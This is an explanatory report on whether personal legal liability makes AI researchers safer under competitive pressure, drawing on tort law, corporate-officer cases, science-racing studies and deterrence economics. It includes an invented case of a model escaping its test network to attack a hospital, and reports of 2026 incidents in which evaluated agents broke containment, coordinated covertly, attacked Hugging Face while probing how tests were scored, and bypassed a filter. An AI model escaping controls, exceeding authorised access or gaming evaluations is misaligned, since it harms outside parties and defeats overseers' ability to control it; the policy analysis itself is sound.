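# Does personal liability make researchers in competitive, high-risk fields behave more safely?

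## What is personal liability, and whom does it reach inside a laboratory?

Personal liability is legal responsibility that falls on a named individual, who may have to pay damages or a fine, lose a professional licence or, for some offences, go to prison. Enterprise liability falls on the organisation for what its people or products do, and is much more common in business. But governments have also long pursued individuals. The United States, for example, prosecuted company managers over impure food and drugs under a 1906 statute. Personal liability is meant to make people take more care by giving them something of their own to lose.

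In this report, safety behaviour means what people do about risk, including how much they test, whether they report a problem, and when they delay, refuse or stop work. It matters most where a mistake could hurt many people and rivals are racing each other. Artificial intelligence is now such a field, because a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models and compete to release them first.

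### An invented release decision

Suppose an AI laboratory has a new model ready for release. In 4 of 200 test runs, the model got out of its closed network and tried to log in to outside machines. The researcher who ran the tests suspects that the test was badly configured, but she cannot rule out a problem with the model itself, and she asks for two more weeks. Her team lead writes the summary for senior management and describes the result as "under investigation, probably an artefact". The chief executive reads the summary and, knowing that a rival will release within days, decides not to wait. A month after the release, the model breaks into a hospital's computers while carrying out a task for a customer. The hospital cancels operations for three days and spends $30 million on repairs.

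Lawyers have analyzed cases much like this hypothetical one. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under current American law, but acknowledge that courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose models. The law remains unsettled. In June 2026, advisers to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* were still meeting to discuss a draft.

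### Negligence and strict liability

The hospital's most obvious claim is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. According to Choi (2024), *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a claimant has to prove it more than 50 per cent likely that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury of a kind that courts recognise. A jury usually decides what was reasonable, and it applies an objective standard, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. The standard varies with the job. Choi suggests that a jury might expect an AI modeller to know what someone with a doctorate in machine learning knows, but expect a person who cleans training data to know only what a school or college graduate knows. Following industry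 practice is not a complete defence if the whole industry is lagging.

In the invented case, the main dispute would probably be over causation. The hospital must show that the break-in would not have happened without the carelessness. If two more weeks of testing would have found nothing, skipping them did not cause the break-in, however bad the decision looks afterwards. The company might also argue that the model acted by itself. Choi finds that argument weak because a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible as long as the general nature of the harm was foreseeable. Here, four test runs had pointed to that kind of harm.

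Negligence also requires an actual injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but owes no damages. Likewise, a laboratory that releases too early nine times owes nothing in tort if nobody is injured.

Choi thinks that customary care may fit AI better than reasonable care. Courts apply this standard to doctors and lawyers, and hold them liable only when they depart from an established practice of the profession. But if every laboratory in a race cuts its testing short, short testing becomes the custom. Choi would presumably answer that courts can still impose liability under this standard for practices so plainly unacceptable that a jury needs no expert to see it. Releasing a model that has got out of its test network might be one such practice, though perhaps not if the team lead honestly read the evidence as an "artefact".

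Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and wants courts to treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems in the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are generally hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. If courts did add AI, the hospital would still have to show that the model caused the damage, but the laboratory would pay even if it had taken its two weeks and found nothing.

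Choi and Weil disagree about what strict liability would achieve. Choi argues that it pushes developers to use what they know about preventing harm, but is only a penalty if they do not know how to prevent it at reasonable cost. Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that because nobody yet knows which steps make a system safe, the law should make the laboratories responsible for finding out, since they have most of the expertise. He added that a laboratory in serious doubt should wait six months for better tools. A developer can wait without understanding the fault, which weakens Choi's objection considerably, but waiting is also the precaution that sets a developer back most when a rival is about to release.

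### Why the company answers for its staff

Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope is fairly wide. *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* (Geistfeld, 2024) reports that the rule most courts follow excludes misconduct with wholly personal motives. Testing a model, summarising the tests and deciding on a release are plainly part of the job, so if any of the three people in the invented case was careless, the company is liable.

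Liability for an employee's wrong extends to the company but not to the employee's boss. Justice Breyer explained this for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). A real estate corporation's salesman had allegedly kept an interracial couple from buying a house. The couple sued the salesman and the corporation, and later David Meyer, whom they described as the corporation's president and sole shareholder. A lower court thought Meyer was liable because he had the power to control the salesman. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the corporation was the employer and that its owner or officer was not liable for an employee's wrong merely for having the right to supervise him.

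The chief executive is not personally liable for the team lead's reassuring summary just because he runs the company. The hospital would have to prove that he was careless himself, for instance that he read the words "under investigation" and went ahead with the release anyway. The researcher, who asked for the delay, is also liable only for her own conduct.

### Criminal fault and the responsible corporate officer

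Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Nobody in the invented laboratory meant the model to attack a hospital, which rules out most of the obvious offences. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the same gap appeared in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face and no existing criminal offence squarely fitted what had happened. Legislatures can write offences that require only negligence. Slabe worked on Australian workplace manslaughter laws under which a company's officers face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work.

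The responsible corporate officer doctrine is an exception in American law to the usual requirement of a guilty mind. It allows a court to convict a senior manager of certain offences for failing to prevent them, even if he neither committed them nor knew of them. The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The majority reasoned that the statute put the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" because he at least had the chance to inform himself, while the public had none. Congress had also heard that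 some manufacturers treated the old penalties as a licence fee for doing illegitimate business.

Four justices dissented. Justice Murphy objected that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known of the shipments. He argued that guilt is personal and that courts should not impute it lightly. The majority declined to say which employees stand in a "responsible relation", and thought it "too treacherous" even to give examples. It left the matter to prosecutors, judges and juries, which gives employees little help in working out in advance whether they are at risk.

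The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) made the rule more definite. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 the FDA found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him again. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse had improved but was still infested. Park said he had given sanitation to dependable subordinates and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

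The Court held that prosecutors make out a case by showing that the defendant had the authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and failed to do so. An officer who claims he was "powerless" must offer some evidence, but the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to act. Delegating did not excuse Park, because the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system of relying on subordinates was not working. His fine was very small, but the maximum penalty for a first offence was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

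In the invented laboratory, this reasoning would apply most strongly to the chief executive, who had the power to stop the release and a written hint that something was wrong. The researcher could credibly claim to have been powerless. The team lead's case is harder to judge, because he could not stop the release but controlled what the chief executive knew. All of this is analogy, however. Breyer cites both decisions as unusually strict rules that the Court applied only because Congress had specified them, and Congress did so for food and drugs.

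A licensing board can suspend a doctor or an engineer, or end their career, without going to court. AI researchers need no licence, so no board can discipline them this way, though an employer can dismiss them and other laboratories can decline to hire them. Choi writes that if the law treated AI developers as professionals, they would probably need their own malpractice insurance, which did not exist when he wrote in 2024.

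### Who would pay the hospital

The hospital wants $30 million, and the researcher has, say, $400,000 in savings. The rule that the employer is liable matters in practice because the person who did the wrong often has "shallower pockets", as Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* puts it. A sensible claimant collects from the richest defendant, and suing the researcher as well would not raise the total. Weil explained to Filan that when several defendants are liable for one injury, most American states let the claimant collect the whole sum from any one of them, but never more than that sum overall.

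Indemnification and directors' and officers' insurance protect individuals even when a claimant names them. Under indemnification, an employer pays an employee's legal costs, damages or settlement. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, pays claims made against its managers. Both may weaken the incentive that liability was meant to create. Breyer cites a 1984 article in which Sykes argues that shifting liability through insurance may leave an agent with less reason to police behaviour.

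A person with too little wealth to pay for the harm she may cause is judgment-proof, so the threat of damages does little to deter her. Once the researcher's $400,000 is gone, a judgment of $30 million costs her no more than one of $1 million. Companies can be judgment-proof too, though at higher sums. Weil told Filan that he understood liability policies to top out at around $10 billion, which Filan calculated would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the value American regulators put on a life. Prison is different because an insurer cannot serve the sentence, and a poor defendant has as much liberty to lose as a rich one.

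The researcher and the chief executive are therefore exposed differently. The researcher is closest to the fault and understands it best, but she has little power over the release and little money to lose, and the company has strong reasons to defend her. The chief executive has power over the release and wealth protected by insurance, and any statute modelled on *Park* would be aimed at him. Contractors may be worse placed than either. Choi warns that AI companies could classify much of their workforce, such as the people who compile and clean data, as independent contractors and then disclaim responsibility for their work.

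### From a rule in law to safer work

Discussions of personal liability often conflate three questions: whether liability exists in law, whether the person expects to bear it, and whether that expectation makes the work safer. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A researcher may be legally answerable for a careless test but reasonably assume that her employer would pay. A chief executive may read about *Park* and fear prison, although no such statute covers his product. Only what people expect can affect their decision to release a product. Weil makes this point to Filan about juries, whose awards can be imprecise as long as developers expect to pay for the risks they take.

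Suppose the chief executive does expect to pay, and grants the two weeks. The hospital is safer if the researcher finds and repairs the fault, but if she reruns the same tests and learns nothing, the laboratory has been cautious without making the hospital safer. The company's lawyers might instead ask for a longer form with more signatures, which would help at trial but wouldn't fix the model. People in medicine call this defensive practice, meaning action taken to protect oneself from blame, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Park's company, Acme, had answered the FDA's letter and described its corrective steps, but in March 1972 the inspectors still found food that rodents had got into. Counting Acme's letters would therefore have given a different picture of its safety than counting contaminated lots.

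Fear of liability could also make things worse. A defender of liability, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, grants that it might give companies strong reasons to eliminate warning shots, the small accidents that reveal a larger danger, without doing much about the danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects when society relies on developers to discover the risks. In the invented laboratory, the easiest way for the researcher to protect herself is to leave the four odd runs out of her report. The chief executive would then have no warning on file at release, and the hospital's lawyers would have a harder case to prove.

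## How do competition and career rewards shape testing and release?

The chief executive in the invented case gave up two weeks of testing because a rival was about to release. Real laboratories publish no common measure of how thoroughly they test a model, so it is hard to tell how often they do the same. Economists have found better records elsewhere, in a database of protein structures and at garages that test car exhausts.

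### Scientists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and builds a model of the molecule that fits the resulting data. Spending longer on this improves the work but raises the risk that another team publishes first. The most promising proteins attract the most teams, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important projects and execute them worst.

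Hill and Stein tested the prediction with the Protein Data Bank, a public repository where journals require scientists to deposit their structures. They defined quality as how well a structure was made, regardless of its importance, and combined three measures of it: how much detail the X-ray data resolve, how well the finished model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many of the molecule's bonds have implausible angles. The repository also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the result, so Hill and Stein could see roughly how long the work took, excluding the months the team had already spent growing the crystal.

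Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure came out. About 8 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in such races. But this count misses scientists who hurried because they feared a rival that did not exist. For most of the analysis, they instead predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They expected proteins with higher predicted citations to draw more competitors.

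Proteins near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) were in races about 60 per cent more often than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter. Hill and Stein also found the drop when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't fully explain it.

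Important proteins may be harder to solve, but this seems to explain little of the effect on quality. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the effect by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared these results with those of the structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many proteins as possible. These teams publish only about a fifth of their structures and have less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained the whole effect, the quality of their work on important proteins should have dropped just as much, but it dropped less. The difference between the two groups implies that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. Hill and Stein consider the 0.4 a cautious estimate because the consortia probably compete a little too.

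When Hill and Stein compared structures that had been in a race with those that had not, the raced ones took about five months less but were almost exactly as good. This fits less neatly with the idea that competition lowers quality. They blame their crude count of races, so they also compare human proteins, which are more contested because of their medical uses, with the proteins of other species. That comparison does show lower quality under competition, but it is valid only if competition is the sole reason the two groups differ in quality, which is difficult to prove. The two estimates are also very far apart, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether noise can explain the gap. The evidence from the consortia is more convincing.

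Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and the others read that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others. Their score on a list of quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower, though the falls were somewhat larger for repeating the key experiment and running further ones. Perhaps they meant to work longer hours, but scientists may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. More than 8,000 researchers in other sciences gave similar answers to the same questions, although most of the people Hill and Stein contacted did not reply.

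Other teams later solved the same proteins again, and their versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. They usually had to start from a new crystal, however, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The scientists who hurried got the credit, while other people paid to redo the work. A second team can replace a poor protein structure, but later testing would not have undone the hospital's three days of cancelled operations.

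Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in the same database to measure how much scientists lose by coming second. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations, though this was still 44 per cent of the citations that the two papers received between them. They were also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scientists who lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and for novices the figure was 34 per cent.

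Scientists overestimate how much they stand to lose from being scooped. The 822 who answered a survey put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but the records show about 3 per cent. They expected to lose 59 per cent of their citations if it happened. Together, these estimates imply an average loss of about 16 per cent of citations from competition at this stage, while the records imply about 0.6 per cent. Some of the hurry in structural biology may therefore come from this overestimate. If people who run AI laboratories make a similar mistake, they will cut more testing than even pure self-interest would justify.

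### Garages competing for customers

The scientists broke no rules by hurrying, but competition led some garages in New York State to break the law. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million exhaust tests by more than 11,000 facilities there. Most motorists want to pass, and a garage that passes them may keep their repair and servicing business for years. Garages could not compete on the price of the test, but they could attract customers by being lenient. Mechanics had various ways to pass a car that polluted too much, such as clearing fault codes from its computer.

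One more rival garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, this meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed. The first nearby rival had roughly three times that effect. New garages, 40 per cent of which closed within a year, responded to local competition much more strongly than established ones.

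Bennett and colleagues could not assign rivals to garages at random, and busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, but two comparisons make competition the most likely cause of the higher pass rates. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at the 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, and had no customers to lose. Where pass rates did rise, the increase was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

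Garages passed dirty cars even though the state could fine them or suspend their licences. The penalties may have prevented some cheating, but competition evidently still encouraged it. The closest parallel in AI is with outside evaluators. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for six days after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that critics complained METR had too little time and access. Nothing suggests that METR went easy on OpenAI. But if laboratories come to choose among several evaluators, some evaluators may learn, as the garages did, that leniency attracts customers.

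### Pay, and the price of objecting

The evidence from inside AI laboratories is mostly pay figures, company announcements and insiders' accounts. Unlike the protein study, it does not isolate the effect of competition, but it gives some idea of what a researcher stands to gain or lose.

The largest reward is stock. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The figures came from data OpenAI had shared with investors, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. A few very large packages could raise this average, so a typical employee may receive much less. After Meta offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people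 away from OpenAI, OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few of them worth millions.

Stock usually vests, which means employees gain ownership of it in stages. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives a standard example for technology companies, in which 20,000 shares vest over four years and someone who leaves after two years keeps 10,000 and forfeits the rest. Often nothing vests until the end of the first year, although OpenAI decided to end its own six-month wait. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because employees may have to wait for a sale the company authorises.

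Employees who own stock bear some of the cost of accidents, but their share can be tiny. Suppose the invented researcher holds $1.5 million of stock in a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in 2026. If the hospital's $30 million reduced the company's value by the same amount, she would lose about $32. If waiting two weeks reduced the company's value by 0.1%, she would lose $1,500, and so would every colleague with the same holding, so asking for more testing is unlikely to help her standing with them. But if an accident could be bad enough to threaten the company itself, a shareholder has good reason to be careful.

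Safety staff are also paid partly in equity. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post dealing with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The person in that post might have to argue against a release, but would gain from a successful one. This does not show that equity distorts anyone's judgement. Many researchers would raise an alarm whatever the personal consequences, and those in demand at rivals can leave more easily than most employees.

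Employees who object can risk their vested equity as well as their unvested shares. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing employees that year to sign a promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused. Roose (2024), in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, put his stake at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the reports, OpenAI withdrew the terms and said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. A threat that large could still have kept people quiet.

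In the week before 5 October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan notes that some of the material reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and that nobody outside the company knew whether it related to a safety incident. The three have since disputed OpenAI's explanation and say the company fired them after they raised concerns about AI, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). They also published a critical letter, which a German report covered under the headline *OpenAI kann KI nicht allein sicher machen* ("OpenAI cannot make AI safe alone", 2026).

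It is too early to say who is right. A company that protects its infrastructure from attack has legitimate reasons to punish leaks, especially after its own agents have attacked others. But Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so his colleagues may well connect his dismissal with safety work. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. For a researcher deciding whether to speak, being fired for disclosing too much is currently a more concrete risk than being held liable in court for withholding information.

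### Testing time and written commitments

Insiders have described pressure on release dates since the start of the current AI race. *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on five people familiar with OpenAI, that employees raised concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), published in the Financial Times, gives more specific claims from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate a model, down from months, and they blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

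OpenAI's reply has some merit, because a laboratory that automates its tests may run more of them in a week than people once ran in a month. A shorter testing period is therefore not necessarily a worse one. Hill and Stein could check in the protein data whether faster work was also poorer, but outsiders usually cannot check this for an AI model. The anonymous sources are also not a random sample, since people who are content with the testing have little reason to call a reporter. Their accounts are good evidence that some staff felt rushed, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI missed a particular danger as a result.

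The companies' published rules show more directly that they take rivals into account. Frontier developers have adopted safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company goes further. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to let it relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and keeping its protections stronger than the other developer's.

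Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone further than most by pledging to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

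There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a careful laboratory stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may reach the dangerous capability first, and the pause will have achieved very little. But every laboratory can reason this way. A company without a significant lead is allowed to continue, and in a close race no company has one, so the exception applies just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far its standard can fall, but a rival's low standard can still lower it.

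A company may use a written exception often or rarely. Anthropic might have continued to pause whenever its staff thought it necessary, and a pledge that the company could rewrite on its own was never a very firm constraint. Within six months of the change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work.

### Why the laboratories paused in 2026

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

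OpenAI then announced on 18 August that, for two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. It later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

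These pauses involved some sacrifice, but they were short and partial. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. Later that month it announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the broader pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

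On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the closest real counterpart to the invented release decision, but it is also the hardest case to check, because it rests on a newspaper's account of tests that outsiders have not seen.

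No court had held any individual liable for these incidents, so fear of being punished again cannot explain the restraint. The simplest explanation is that the danger had become hard to deny. The invented chief executive knew of four odd test runs, which a summary called a probable artefact, while OpenAI's managers knew that hundreds of agents had taken part in an attack on a real company. The managers could reasonably believe that more training under the same controls would lead to another attack, and they knew that outsiders would be watching for one.

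The companies also had money and reputation at stake. OpenAI was seeking a huge amount of new investment, and SmartAsset reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited AI safety as well as timing when he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. A second major breach could have frightened investors and customers far more than the damages from any lawsuit. On this account, ordinary business pressures had some of the effect that personal liability is supposed to have, but only after somebody else's systems had been broken into.

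Government pressure probably contributed later. Nolan records that in September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the attacks. California's attorney general issued a subpoena around the start of October. Both came too late to have prompted the August pause. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, may have acted earlier. Axios reported that the commission's inquiry into the laboratories began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's managers knew of the inquiry when they decided to pause.

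Some of those managers may still have feared being sued or prosecuted, since company lawyers are paid to consider such risks. Without records of the discussions, outsiders cannot tell how much that fear mattered compared with the danger, the investors and the rivals. The timing is a little more informative. The August pauses followed attacks that had already happened, whereas the reported decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed a test result, before any customer had used the model. By then OpenAI had been through a summer of breaches. A laboratory that had not yet had an accident might be less cautious about the same test result, especially with a rival about to release.

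## Why punish the individual as well as the firm?

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between a gain and a risk. Someone who could cut a corner will take care if the penalty she expects is larger than what she would gain. The expected penalty has three parts:

expected penalty = chance of harm × chance that she has to answer for it × sanction

The sanction is whatever she would lose, such as money, a career or her liberty.

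Suppose a researcher can earn $200,000 by skipping a test, perhaps as a bonus for finishing early. Skipping it adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. If the accident happens, a court has a 20 per cent chance of holding her responsible. She owns $2 million, and nobody else will pay on her behalf. Her expected penalty is 1 per cent of 20 per cent of $2 million, or $4,000. The expected harm to everyone else is 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million. Skipping the test is very bad for society, but it earns her fifty times her expected penalty.

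Now suppose her employer can pay the whole $1 billion and faces the same 20 per cent chance of having to pay it if the harm occurs. Its expected loss is $2 million, which is 500 times hers but only a fifth of the expected harm.

The researcher's penalty is so small because she will probably escape blame and because she could not pay the full damages if she were blamed. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize scholars for treating these two problems as one. They need different remedies. If the company escapes liability four times in five, a court can multiply the damages by five when it is held liable. Raising the damages to $5 billion offsets the 20 per cent chance of liability and brings the company's expected loss back up to $10 million. Multiplying the damages against the researcher achieves nothing, because she still has only $2 million.

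### Harm beyond anyone's means

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the classic analysis of judgment-proof people, who cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. Shavell points out that such people may take too little care and may also take up dangerous activities they should avoid. In his example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

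Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, care only lowers the chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence someone who takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. He therefore has more reason to take proper care, and may do so even if his wealth falls somewhat short of the harm. The invented researcher's shortfall is much too large for this to work. If a 1 per cent risk of the accident remained after the test, running it would save her $4,000 under strict liability and $8,000 under negligence, but she would give up $200,000.

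One remedy Shavell considers is extending liability to someone who has more money and can control the person taking the risk. For an employee, that is usually the employer.

### The case for leaving discipline to the firm

A company that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to prevent them. Unlike a court, its managers see the work as it happens, and they can move or dismiss a careless employee without proving anything to a jury. In the invented case, the company also created the temptation, and could remove it by paying the bonus only after the test.

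Polinsky and Shavell (1993) formalize this argument in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. They assume that the firm is strictly liable for all the harm its employees cause. If an employee has enough wealth, the firm can write a contract that makes him as careful as society would want, so the state need not punish him. Fining a poorer employee also adds nothing if the state can take no more from him than the firm could. Employees who face fines also ask for higher wages, so the firm ends up paying for the fines.

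However, the employee would need a lot of wealth that the firm could collect. In one of their examples, the employee would need $939,000 when an accident would do $1 million of harm. They mention the captain of a supertanker, who can cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage but owns a tiny fraction of that.

Punishing the firm more harshly may not remove the need to punish individuals. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) treats the design of the firm's own liability as a separate question from how to divide liability between the firm and its staff. Polinsky and Shavell think that making a firm pay more than the harm it caused generally does no good, unless the firm often escapes liability. In their view, the firm already has enough reason to control its employees, and the extra cost only makes its products too expensive. They concede that a larger penalty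 might lead it to supervise more closely. Hamdani and Klement, who discuss the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

Leaving discipline to the firm also works only if the firm wants the test done. The invented company's expected liability for skipping it is $2 million. If an earlier release is worth $5 million to the company, perhaps because a rival is close behind, its managers would rather skip the test. Threatening the researcher's savings would hardly deter them, since they could cover her expected penalty with another $4,000 in pay. Polinsky and Shavell's model omits this problem by assuming the firm pays for all the harm.

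### What the state can add

Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punishing employees starts from a company that wants its workers to be careful but cannot get them to be. In their main example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4 per cent if a worker is careless and 1 per cent if he is careful. Taking care costs him $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so he should do it.

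After an accident, the firm can do no more than withhold the researcher's pay. It must also offer him an average of $30,000 after the cost of care, or he won't take the job. The state can punish him more, because it can fine him and he has another $100,000 that the firm cannot take. The table compares the two situations.

| | Firm can only withhold pay | State adds a $100,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
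| Wage if there is no accident | $32,323 | $33,333 |
| Worker's expected income if careful, after the cost of care | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Worker's expected income if careless | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| What he chooses | Carelessness | Care |
| Firm's total cost per worker | $50,000 | $38,000 |

When the worker faces a fine, the firm pays a higher wage but has far fewer accidents, so its total cost falls. It would fall by another $1,000 if the courts subtracted the worker's fine from what the firm owes, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend.

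The argument depends on the state being able to take more from an employee than his employer can. An employer who sues a former employee has to find his assets first. The state can jail someone for not paying a fine, which gives him a strong reason to use up his savings and borrow from relatives. If the money he can raise is still too little, the state can use prison as the punishment itself. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe prison as a possible second-best option where an employee's wealth, or a legal cap on fines, limits what a fine can do. It is second best because prisons are expensive and society loses the prisoner's work.

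Polinsky and Shavell want strict liability for firms but a negligence standard for employees. An employee who knows that taking care will fully protect him from punishment has a strong reason to do so. If the threat of prison works and courts make no mistakes, the state never has to imprison anyone.

Their 1993 article assumed that even the top officers of most corporations were unlikely to own several million dollars. Many people at frontier developers now own more than that, so a fine could hurt them more than Polinsky and Shavell expected. But the possible harm is also far larger than in their example. The invented researcher has a one in 500 chance of punishment, so the sanction would have to be as bad for her as losing $100 million to outweigh her $200,000. A long prison sentence might be that bad for some people, but that is a lot to require of any punishment, and making punishment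 more likely looks more promising.

### Certainty and severity

Likelihood and severity count equally in the formula. Doubling either the chance that a court holds the researcher responsible or the sanction itself would raise her expected penalty to $8,000, provided she could pay the larger sanction.

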